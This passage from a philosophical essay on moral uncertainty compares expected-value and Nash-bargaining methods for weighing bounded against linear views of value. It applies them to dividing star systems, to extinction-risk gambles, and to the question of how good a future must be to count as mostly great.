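The favorable division of the stars also depends on this. Suppose the representatives bargain over one star system at a time, and each system must go entirely to one side. Each bargain then has only two options, so with even credence the solution is a coin toss. This is true even if the bounded representative already has a billion systems and would gain practically nothing from another, because the size of a gain on a view's own scale doesn't affect a bargain between two options. After 10^22 tosses, each representative would have about half of the stars, instead of 32 going to the bounded representative and the rest to the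 linear one.

If they instead divided the stars one galaxy at a time, the bounded representative would get about 17 systems in each galaxy. With 20 billion galaxies, that comes to 3.4 × 10^11 systems, still a negligible share of the total. So separate bargains can also give the good result, but only if each covers far more than the bounded view needs.

### Splitting or tossing a coin

Many people who are unsure which of two causes matters more want to give some money to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed budget and is torn between a theory that strongly favours fighting poverty and one that strongly favours helping animals. Under MEC, he should give everything to one cause unless the two tie, provided the value of his donations is proportional to the money spent. The Nash solution can split the budget in proportion to his credences if the disagreement point is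 the anti-utopia point.

But James could also toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to the winner. On each theory, this has the same expected value as splitting the money, so the Nash method ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. They conclude that either splitting isn't better, or the value of donations isn't proportional to the money spent, in which case MEC can recommend splitting too.

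The indifference comes from the kind of risk that the method avoids. Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing

Σ pᵢ · log(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d)).

The logarithm penalizes options that leave one theory with a small gain. But each uᵢ(a) is already an average over the possible outcomes, so the formula penalizes only risk about which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts and two equally credible theories. The first act has an even chance of being worth 2 or 1 on each theory. The second is certain to be worth 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. If the theories share a scale, both acts have the same overall chances of being worth 2 or 1, but with a disagreement point of 0, the first has a product of 1.5 and the second only 1.41. The formula can therefore treat an act that might turn out extremely well or extremely badly on every theory as just as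 safe as one whose result is certain.

Someone might defend the coin toss by saying that if many people in James's position tossed coins, their combined donations would be split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this concerns how people should coordinate, and that we should first work out what one uncertain person ought to do.

In the division of the stars, the bounded representative would prefer 32 stars for certain, which are worth almost 1 on the bounded view, to an even chance of having all of them, which is worth only 0.5. The objection therefore applies when both views are linear in the resources at stake, as James's are, but much less when one is linear and the other is bounded.

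In the choice between utopia and the gamble, Nash bargaining ranks a coin toss between the two above either option. Suppose q is 9 × 10^-12, so that both options have the same Nash product when extinction is the disagreement point. With even credence in the two views, the coin toss has a product about 150,000 times higher than either option. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself, because any method that truly differs from MEC must violate one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

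Choosing by coin toss causes a practical difficulty. Suppose the coin comes up in favour of the gamble. The person's credences, options and disagreement point are unchanged, so applying the method again leads to another toss. She can act on the first result only if she has committed to it and stops applying the method.

### The case for and against bargaining

In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. They compare it mainly with versions that equalize a measure of spread, such as the variance. Like bargaining, these versions need no prior comparison between theories, but they don't treat a lottery as a compromise. They also avoid the problem of small worlds, as long as the theories treat the decisions as separable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the best reason to resist their conclusion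 is that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism. In the 2024 published version, they call it an open question which approach is better.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining by questioning the analogy between moral uncertainty and ordinary gambling. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but philosophers dispute whether moral theories have any common unit. They also think a morally uncertain person should look for a good compromise between her theories, and that a rule designed to find the best gamble is less suited to finding one.

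Moral Marketplace Theory has rules that address the main objections. It uses proportional shares to set the disagreement point, and it avoids randomizing by following the lottery's most likely result. It sets the size of a bargain by considering together everything a person can decide at once.

This last rule would also help with the stars if one policy could cover many galaxies. But with proportional shares as the disagreement point, the linear representative still couldn't get more than half of the stars without offering something else in return.

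Avoiding randomization doesn't settle the choice between utopia and the gamble either. If credence is split evenly between the two views, the marketplace lottery gives both options the same chance, and Kaczmarek and colleagues say that either is then permissible. If we apply their rule with extinction as the disagreement point, the gamble is the more likely option whenever q is above 9 × 10^-12. The person should then take the gamble outright, even though the lottery would have given her almost an even chance of keeping utopia.

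## Agreements made before the size of the universe is known

Bargaining couldn't settle how much extinction risk to accept, because the linear representative had nothing to offer the bounded representative in return for a concession. It would have had something to offer if they had bargained before anyone knew how large the universe was.

Suppose the representatives think there is a 99% chance that humanity can reach 10^22 star systems and a 1% chance that it can reach 10^30. On the linear view, the smaller universe adds 0.99 × 10^22 star systems to the expected stakes, and the larger one adds 0.01 × 10^30, or 10^28. On the bounded view, the best feasible future is worth almost exactly 1 in either universe, so the smaller universe adds about 0.99 to the expected stakes and the larger one about 0.01, the same as their probabilities.

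| Star systems within reach | Probability | Share of the linear view's stakes | Share of the bounded view's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 99% | about one millionth | 99% |
| 10^30 | 1% | almost all | 1% |

If credence is split evenly between the two views and their representatives make no agreement, each has a 50% chance of deciding what humanity does, whatever the size of the universe. Each can then expect half of what it would get by always deciding. They could agree that the bounded representative will decide if the universe is the smaller one and the linear representative if it is the larger. This would raise the bounded representative's expected share to 99% and the linear representative's to all but a millionth. This complete swap is the Nash solution. If disagreement leads to a lottery weighted by credence, the swap remains the Nash solution for any credence in the linear view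 between about 10% and 99.9%.

Astronomers then report that 10^22 star systems are within reach. If the agreement still holds, the bounded view swamps the linear view, rather than the reverse. Even someone who is 99% sure of the linear view should follow the bounded view, and should give up common-sense utopia only for at least an 80% chance of the best feasible future.

The reversal depends on bargaining. MEC with a fixed exchange rate adds up value across the possible universes, so the best policy for the smaller universe doesn't depend on what happens in the larger one, and the linear view prevails in both.

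### How the argument developed

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, raised the idea in a 2014 post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* "Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's term for the value humanity loses by leaving the stars unused. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but by 2014 the best guess was a limit of around 10^120 operations.

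Wei Dai imagines two people when that limit and a vastly higher one, 3^^^3 operations, seemed equally likely. (3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s.) Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is the larger. Eve expects to gain $450,000. Tom gains by his own standards if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the larger universe.

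Delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals, so in the universe we seem to inhabit, the delegates who care little about unused stars would be in control. This made Wei Dai more sceptical of the parliamentary model. But if such trades are forbidden, a person might choose one option even though all her theories rank the same alternative above it.

Larks's *Moral Trade, Impact Distributions and Large Worlds* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2024) applies the idea to people as well as universes. On a deontological theory, each person's good behavior matters equally. On an aggregative theory, the total good that people do matters, and a few people can do far more than the rest. If impact follows a log-normal distribution, the least influential 75% of people might have only about 38% of the total. If the deontological theory guides those people and the aggregative theory guides the other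 quarter, the deontological theory guides 75% of what matters by its own standard and the aggregative theory guides 62% by its own, compared with 50% each if they split their influence over everyone evenly. Most people would keep to rules against lying and stealing, while leaders would maximize total welfare.

The 38% figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in the natural logarithm of impact. If the standard deviation were 2, the bottom 75% would hold only about 9% of the impact, and the aggregative theory would get about 91% of what it cares about by guiding the same top quarter.

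Larks then imagines theories bargaining with full knowledge of logic and metaphysics but none of physics. Larks suggests that, because we have found the part of the universe we can reach to be finite and rather small, we should reduce either our credence in aggregative theories or their influence. Only the reduction in influence could result from a bargain, because the number of stars within reach is no evidence about whether value adds up.

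Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in a footnote a way to resist their conclusion that the fairest ways of weighing bounded against unbounded views are fussy. They write that people who held unbounded views, but didn't know what the world is like, would want those views to have the most influence where far more value is possible than here, so the views should have very little influence on what we do. An agreement made in such ignorance also avoids the cosmology objection to range normalization, because the linear view gains influence when astronomers find more galaxies.

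But the footnote's conclusion doesn't hold for resources the two sides can divide. Suppose again that each view counts only the star systems used in its preferred way, and that neither side gets any if they fail to agree. With even credence and the same two possible universes, the Nash solution gives the bounded representative about 40 star systems in either universe, up from 32 when the smaller one was certain. The linear representative gets the rest. If each side instead starts with half the stars in each universe, the linear representative gives up about 40 systems in the smaller universe, keeping nearly half of it, and gets all but about 5 × 10^21 systems in the larger. The bounded view controls our universe only through decisions that can't be divided this way, such as how much extinction risk to run.

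### Whether an agreement nobody made can bind

People could make deals like this in real life. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which is about bargains over future wealth, describes Annie, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who values wealth logarithmically. They will split either 200 units of resources or 20 equally, and the two totals are equally likely. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units of his half if there are 200, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 of hers if there are 20. The deal raises Annie's expected holdings from 55 units to 66. For Bob, it is as good as raising a guaranteed holding from 31.6 units to 35.5.

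Forethought calculates that a small trader who cares only about an outcome with probability q can multiply her holdings in that outcome by at most 1/q, however much is at stake. By the same calculation, if the larger universe has a probability of 1% and a linear view has a credence of 0.1%, trading away the view's influence in the smaller universe at fair odds could raise that view's chance of deciding in the larger one from 0.1% to about 10%.

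Annie and Bob have to sign their agreement before they learn which outcome is real, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes. After that, the loser's regret is no reason to cancel it. But no such agreement was ever made between the linear and bounded views, and someone who asks what its terms would have been already knows how large the universe is.

In *Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) argues that the timing of a commitment is decisive. One of his examples is the counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a large sum to anyone who would have handed over the $100. Someone who considers this before the toss should commit to paying, but someone who first hears of it after the coin has landed tails gains nothing by paying. An agent who doesn't yet exist can't commit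 in advance, so Armstrong concludes that it is always too late to insure against having existed with different values.

A defender can reply that every bargain between a person's moral views is imaginary, so the fact that nobody signed this one doesn't count against it in particular. But the defender still has to justify imagining the parties as ignorant of something the person knows. Wei Dai's point about options that every theory ranks lower doesn't justify this. Before anyone knows the size of the universe, both views rank the swap above a coin toss. Once the person knows that the universe is the smaller one, the linear view ranks the swap below a coin toss, so she can refuse it without choosing anything that both views rank lower. Keeping to the swap anyway would be a form of resolute choice, but she would be following a plan she never made.

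The argument is stronger when applied to evidence we don't yet have. Cosmologists may still be wrong about how far humanity can travel. A person could decide now to follow the bounded view if later evidence confirms the figure of 10^22, and the linear view if the true figure is far higher. The representatives of the two views would then be making a deal while either outcome was still possible, though the linear one would ask for more if she thought a larger universe very unlikely.

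Armstrong also allows an exception if the other universes exist and we care what happens in them. People in our universe who follow the bounded view might then be doing their part in an exchange with people in larger universes who follow the linear one. The post *Universes can specialize* (2026) develops this idea, suggesting that most universes aren't especially large or productive, and that people may use them mostly for preferences that don't grow with scale. The exchange requires no communication, but each side has to predict how the other will behave. One commenter objected that nobody benefits from goods that can never reach them. On the linear view, a flourishing world has the same value wherever it is, so this objection doesn't apply. It is still doubtful whether such universes exist and whether anyone could predict what their inhabitants do.

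### Whether our universe is one of the small ones

In the example of 10^22 and 10^30 star systems, our universe is the smaller of two possibilities. If credence is split evenly between the two views, both representatives would accept the complete swap whenever the probability of the larger universe is between about one in 100 million and one half. But the argument does not require the alternatives to our universe to be larger.

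If the representatives had bargained before the 1920s, when astronomers thought the universe was more than a billion times smaller, they might have given a 99% probability to 10^13 reachable star systems and a 1% probability to 10^22. By the same reasoning, the bounded representative would have taken the universe with 10^13 systems and the linear representative the one with 10^22, which is ours. Wei Dai's example gives the opposite result because estimates of the amount of possible computation went down. So the imaginary date of the agreement can determine which view we should follow now.

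Bargaining in complete ignorance of physics avoids the need to choose a date for the agreement, but it requires a prior over every possible size of the universe. If each tenfold increase in size lowers the probability by a factor of ten or less, the expected number of reachable star systems is infinite. Any finite universe then has a zero share of the linear view's stakes, and the linear representative would give up our universe in exchange for almost anything.

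If the probability falls faster, the result can reverse. Suppose that the smallest possible universe has one reachable star system and that each tenfold increase in size makes a universe twenty times less likely. The one-system universe then has a probability of 95% but only half of the linear view's stakes. With even credence and extinction as the disagreement point, the bounded representative gets that universe under the Nash solution, and the linear representative gets every larger one, including ours, whose 10^22 reachable star systems are few compared with 10^30 but far more than one.

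### Steeper views and infinite universes

Larks raises the possibility that some views give even more weight to the largest worlds than linear views do. On a *quadratic view*, for example, value grows with the square of the number of well-used star systems. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-trillion chance of a universe with 10^38 star systems within reach.

| Star systems within reach | Share of bounded stakes | Share of linear stakes | Share of quadratic stakes |
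|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 99% | about one millionth | 10^-20 |
| 10^30 | 1% | 99% | about one millionth |
| 10^38 | one trillionth | 1% | almost all |

With equal credence in the three views, the Nash solution gives each representative the universe where its share is largest. As Larks expects, the quadratic representative gets the largest universe instead of the linear one. But the linear representative doesn't get our universe back, because it still cares far more about the middle universe.

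Infinite universes would make the trade more extreme. Larks suggests that representatives of aggregative theories might give up all their influence over finite worlds for control of infinite ones. This makes sense only if people in an infinite universe can change how much value it contains. By the ordinary arithmetic that Bostrom describes, they can't change a total that is already infinite, so the linear representative would have no reason to trade for influence there. Larks mentions this problem and the possibility that infinite worlds are logically impossible.

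The essay *On infinite ethics* describes two ways someone might influence infinitely many lives. The first is causal and needs speculative physics, such as a way to create new universes. The second needs only evidential decision theory and a universe with infinitely many observers, which the essay considers a live hypothesis. If infinitely many people very similar to you face a choice like yours, your donation to charity is evidence that they all donate. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies similar reasoning to agents with different values in parts of the universe that can't affect each other. Each agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too, so all of them can gain.

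If this kind of influence counts, our universe may be one of the infinite ones. The agreement would then give our universe to the linear view, even though our spacecraft can reach only 10^22 stars.

Wei Dai returned to the subject in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), conceding that a total utilitarian might not accept the argument from hypothetical deals. Dai suggests looking for ways to affect much larger universes from this one. For example, if our universe is a simulation, we might be able to escape into a richer universe that is running it. A small chance of this wouldn't undo the swap. In the example with 10^22 and 10^30 star systems, a universe that appears to offer only 10^22 would need about a 1% chance of giving access to 10^30 to hold half of the linear view's stakes.

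Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such possibilities could also change how a linear view ranks uses of resources within our universe. A civilisation trying to create infinite value, or to trade with whoever might be simulating it, would try the most promising route first and then less and less likely ones, so each further galaxy could add less than the one before. They think the view would still be very fussy, because in nearly all futures civilisation would not aim at anything so specific.

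## What each method implies for how good a future must be

A future counts as mostly great if getting it for certain is better than a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction, so most of the methods discussed so far imply how good a future must be to count. The table gives the break-even probability for someone with equal credence in the linear and bounded views of the running example, and the number of well-used star systems a future needs to be mostly great.

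| Method | Break-even probability | Star systems in a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| MEC, views agree about the first good lives | 1.5 × 10^-22 | half of all |
| MEC, views agree about common-sense utopia | 2 × 10^-22 | half of all |
| MEC, views agree about a flourishing Milky Way | 4 × 10^-11 | half of all |
| MEC, equal variance (prior of 0.2, 0.79, 0.01) | 0.19 | 35% of all |
| MEC, equal range | 0.4 | about 30 |
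| Bounded decision utility, applied to whole options | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| Bounded decision utility, applied to outcomes | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Nash bargaining without lotteries, extinction if no deal | 9 × 10^-12 | a quarter of all |
| Following the more credible view | 10^-22 or 0.8 | half of all, or 0.43 |
| Agreement made in ignorance, if our universe is the smaller | 0.8 | 0.43 |

None of the five versions of MEC in the table makes common-sense utopia mostly great. With equal ranges, this utopia is worth 0.8 times the person's credence in the bounded view, so she would need more than 62.5% credence in that view for it to be mostly great. With equal variance, she would need 84%. If the views agree about the value of the first good lives, her credence in the linear view would have to be below about 4 × 10^-23.

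Even with equal credence in the two views, the result changes if the prior used to equalize variance makes extinction much less likely than the best feasible future, or if the range includes futures far larger than any humanity could achieve.

Common-sense utopia can also fall short even when the standard is easy to meet. With equal ranges and 50% credence in each view, a civilisation needs only about 30 star systems for a mostly-great future. But small changes in credence greatly change this figure. With 51% credence in the bounded view, 2.4 star systems are enough, while with 49%, it takes 2% of all reachable star systems, or about 400 million galaxies.

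These figures assume that people use each star system as well as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that doing badly on one of them loses most of the value. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future achieves only 1/32 of the possible value. If every star system achieved 1/32 of its potential, even using every reachable star system would not make a future mostly great on the linear view. On the bounded view, 14 star systems would be enough. With equal ranges and even credence across the two views, about 940 would be needed.

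The Nash figures need more caution, because bargaining doesn't produce a single value function. A guarantee of a quarter of all star systems ties with an even chance of the best feasible future because both have a Nash product of 0.25. If the disagreement point were common-sense utopia instead of extinction, the bounded representative would veto the even gamble, and common-sense utopia would pass the test.

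### Three views and two options

The running example leaves out futures worse than extinction, but Moorhouse and MacAskill include them when they compare linear, upper-bounded and doubly bounded views. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. The worst feasible future is then worth −1 on the linear and doubly bounded views, but −10,000 on the upper-bounded view, which has no lower limit.

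When a person splits their credence equally among the three views, averaging without rescaling gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.53, just enough to be mostly great. It reaches that threshold because two of the three views are bounded, so bounded views get 67% of the credence.

The next table gives the expected value on each view of Moorhouse and MacAskill's safe and ambitious options, which they call safety-focused and upside-focused.

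| Option | Linear | Upper-bounded | Doubly bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused: 5% eutopia, 90% common-sense utopia, 5% extinction | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused: 70% eutopia, 20% extinction, 10% dystopia | 0.6 | −999 | 0.6 |

They report that fixing the values of extinction and the best feasible future strongly favours the safety-focused option. Equalising variance favours it narrowly, but the pairwise chain of comparisons strongly favours the upside-focused option.

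We can recompute most of these results from the same values. In the next table, the units differ between rows, so the two options' scores can be compared only within a row. But the value of common-sense utopia is always on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

| Gap or spread that is equal on all three views | Value of common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
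|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.137 | 0.167 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Variance, four futures equally likely | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| None (pairwise chain) | 0.00026 | 167 | 1,667 |

Common-sense utopia is mostly great only on the first scale, which is also the only one that favours the safety-focused option. Fixing the values of the worst and best futures instead makes the upside-focused option slightly better than the safety-focused one, although this is also a form of range normalization.

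The variance row differs from Moorhouse and MacAskill's narrow verdict for safety because it uses a different prior. Another prior would strongly favour safety. If the probabilities are 0.1 for the best feasible future, 0.7 for common-sense utopia, 0.1999 for extinction and 0.0001 for dystopia, the safety-focused option scores 0.82 and the upside-focused option −2.07. Equal variance therefore gives no single verdict on this choice until someone has defended a prior.

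### Bads without a limit

The 10% chance of dystopia explains the extreme score in the first row. If it were a chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would be worth 0.7 on every view and would beat the safety-focused option's 0.53. On that scale, even a one-in-20,000 chance of dystopia would reverse the choice.

A tiny credence in the upper-bounded view has the same effect. A person who divides almost all her credence evenly between the linear and doubly bounded views should still choose safety if she gives the upper-bounded view a credence of about one in 5,000. The upper-bounded view, which limits goods, outweighs the linear view here because the scale makes the worst feasible future 10,000 times as bad on the upper-bounded view as on the linear one.

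Equalizing the distance from worst to best across views removes most of this influence. The worst feasible future is then only about twice as bad on the upper-bounded view as on the others. But the same rescaling shrinks the value of goods on that view to almost nothing, so its preference for common-sense utopia gets little weight too.

On the pairwise chain, the linear and upper-bounded views agree about how bad the worst feasible future is, and on the linear view the best feasible future is as good as the worst is bad. In the combined ranking, the worst future is about twice as bad as the best is good. The upside-focused option remains better until that ratio reaches 6.5. MacAskill estimates that bads deserve four to ten times the weight of goods. If that range also applied to the worst and best feasible futures, it would be uncertain whether the upside-focused option is better, even on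 the method that seems to favour it most.

One response would be to limit how bad a future can be as well. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues that this is very implausible. Suppose the solar system is going to become a hell full of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology might painlessly end civilisation first, but if it fails, the hell will contain ten times as many beings. If ten times as many is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if its chance of success is above 90%. But if the smaller hell is already close to the lower limit of value, the larger one would be hardly any worse, so a slight chance of success would be enough.

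A bounded view with no lower limit, however, tends to favour extinction. If common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit, the worst possible future across 10^22 star systems is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best possible future is good. Humanity's survival would then have negative expected value if the probability that someone fills the reachable universe with suffering were more than one in 10^22. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that human survival could still be better than extinction if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and were more likely to fill it with suffering.

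OscarD, a commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the argument, proposed a different bounded view (finm is Moorhouse's username). The value of the world would be average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that levels off, but bad worlds would keep getting worse in proportion to their size. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others hardly changes average welfare or the population, so this view avoids the sudden jump from worthless to mostly great that can occur when a view nets out goods and bads before applying a limit. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and that extinction would probably have a very positive expected value on OscarD's version. OscarD accepted that this implication was an important weakness.

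*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a related objection to the model in which value is a product of factors between 0 and 1. The model can't represent a future worse than extinction, so it can make anything that increases humanity's power look beneficial. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse explained that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that this didn't mean they were unlikely or unimportant. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to isolate what makes a good future better, but a comparison of real policies has to include them.

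### Whether the fairest methods are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the fairest ways of weighing bounded and unbounded views are fussy. They argue that the most plausible statistical method, equal variance, and the most plausible non-statistical method, the pairwise chain, both make the gap between extinction and the best feasible future larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded one. The unbounded view should therefore determine most choices between options that are all better than extinction. They present this tentatively because comparing theories is so difficult.

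The conclusion depends on credence as well as the size of the gap. With two views, the combined standard requires a vast civilisation only if the linear view's credence multiplied by its stakes exceeds the same product for the bounded view. If the linear view's stakes are 3.2 times as large, as they are under equal variance with the prior in the first table, a small interstellar civilisation counts as mostly great once credence in the bounded view passes about 76%. With the pairwise chain, the linear view's stakes are so much larger that no ordinary credence in the bounded view would make the combined standard easygoing.

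Other methods give less support to Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion. If better gambles define value, applying bounded decision utility to outcomes makes common-sense utopia mostly great. Following the most credible view is easygoing whenever that view is the bounded one, and even giving the views equal variance is easygoing if the prior gives enough weight to universes far larger than ours. As Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote, an agreement made in ignorance could also give our universe to the bounded view.

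Equal range is a less clear case. It falls between easygoing and fussy when credence is split evenly. The cosmology objection is also much weaker if equal range is only meant to share influence fairly.

The researcher Carl Shulman's objection to MacAskill and finm depends on this choice of scale. If the best futures require many things to go right at once, an intervention might raise humanity's achievement only from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the optimum. Shulman argues that preventing a disaster matters far more in worlds where people would otherwise reach the optimum. MacAskill accepts this when the optimum is easy to reach because people converge on good values, but not when it is easy to reach because value is bounded. If value is bounded, comparing fractions of the optimum amounts to treating both views' total stakes as equal, which MacAskill says "would be a big mistake".

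The choice of method reverses the ranking of two projects in the running example. One expands a civilisation from 10^12 well-used star systems to 10^13, which on the linear view raises the future's value from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the optimum. The other lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point when humanity would otherwise reach common-sense utopia. If the two views get equal credence and equal ranges of value, lowering the risk is worth about nine million times as much as the expansion. If they are instead scaled to agree on the value of the first good lives, the expansion is worth about 600 trillion times as much as lowering the risk. This problem doesn't affect Shulman's reasoning about convergence, because it compares futures by the standards of a single view.

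In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the linear view's dominance more directly. Suppose value is equally likely to be bounded or unbounded. Getting 10 billion units of value only if value is unbounded seems better than getting 50,000 units only if it is bounded. A tiny chance of infinite value, if value is unbounded, seems better still. By transitivity, that tiny chance is better than the 50,000 units.

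Michael O'Connor replied that value isn't a countable commodity like apples, and that different theories need not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument requires only a few clear comparisons between outcomes on different theories, not a shared unit. But comparing the first two prizes already assumes a lot. If both views are given equal ranges, ten billion star systems on the linear view are worth only 10^-12 of the best feasible future, far less than a single star system on the bounded view. The argument is persuasive for someone who already accepts that a good life has the same value on both views, but it gives doubters little reason to accept that.

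MacAskill's later *Beyond Existential Risk* compares five ways of putting bounded and unbounded views on one scale. It finds that none makes the best outcomes more valuable on a reasonable bounded view than on an unbounded one, though under equal variance this doesn't hold for every prior. The finding agrees with the earlier conclusion that unbounded views should have more influence.

The same essay then considers views that differ about how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. They might be ten times better on one view, a thousand times better on another and 100,000 times better on a third. If the views are put on a common scale by giving them equal variance, or by assuming they agree about some everyday difference, such as how bad it is to stub a toe, the more extreme views have larger stakes. To offset this, credence would have to fall a hundredfold from each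 view to the next, which seems unreasonable. The most extreme views therefore dominate, and the expected value of the best use of resources may have no finite limit. The essay takes this as a sign that such methods give too much weight to views with extreme upsides.

This counts against the methods that most strongly support fussiness. If someone accepted their results anyway, the standard for a good future would keep rising beyond the one set by the linear view. A universe full of lives that are excellent on the linear view might achieve almost none of the value possible on a more extreme view.

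### How demanding the target is and how much risk to take

Fussiness concerns which futures are close to the best, not how much risk people should take to reach them. The two are easy to confuse because value is defined in terms of gambles. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.4, a 60% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is a better prospect than certain common-sense utopia. But as Forethought notes in its essay, a person could accept this ranking and still refuse the gamble.

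A demanding standard can also matter without a gamble of this kind. MacAskill compares eliminating the risk of near-term catastrophe with making every surviving future as good as possible. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and can expect a tenth of the achievable value if it survives, eliminating the risk would add 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much.

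Suppose that humanity will reach common-sense utopia if it survives. Someone certain of the bounded view would consider the two improvements equally valuable. With equal ranges and even credence, improving the surviving futures would be six times as valuable as the other improvement. With equal variance, under the prior in the first table, it would be 17 times as valuable, and if the views agreed about the first good lives, nearly 3 × 10^22 times. These ratios measure the size of the possible gain, not how easy it would be to achieve. Still, they show that a fussy view can favour patient work on a better future as well as dangerous bets.

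*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a case with ordinary probabilities, in which a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. In the running example, suppose this means 5% fewer well-used star systems in an otherwise best feasible future. The linear view values the future at 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it. On the bounded view, the loss of star systems makes almost no difference, so the government is better. With equal ranges, a person should support the government only if her credence in the bounded view is above 80%. Refusing it means accepting a 1% risk of extinction for a better future, which is far less than the near-certain extinction that the linear view can favour in other choices.

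An easygoing view can also imply that extinction is better than survival, as the upper-bounded view does when survival carries even a small risk of vast suffering. Choices about survival depend on how a good future compares with both the best and the worst futures, and the first comparison doesn't determine the second.

Moorhouse also warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* against letting the scale distort how people feel about a good future. A value of 0.00001 means only that far better futures are possible, though it may suggest something barren. The joy and freedom in common-sense utopia would be just as real even if the best feasible future were 10^22 times as good.

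When people can divide resources, they may be able to meet a demanding standard without taking extra risk. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) suggests giving a tiny part of the universe to theories that a few resources can satisfy and the rest to theories on which more is always better. For example, one theory might value humanity's survival but give little weight to its numbers, while another favours filling the universe with welfare. In the running example, the Nash solution gave the bounded view about 32 star systems and the linear view the rest, which was almost ideal on both views. To reach that outcome, a civilisation would still have to settle most of the reachable universe and use it well, so the target remains narrow on the linear view.
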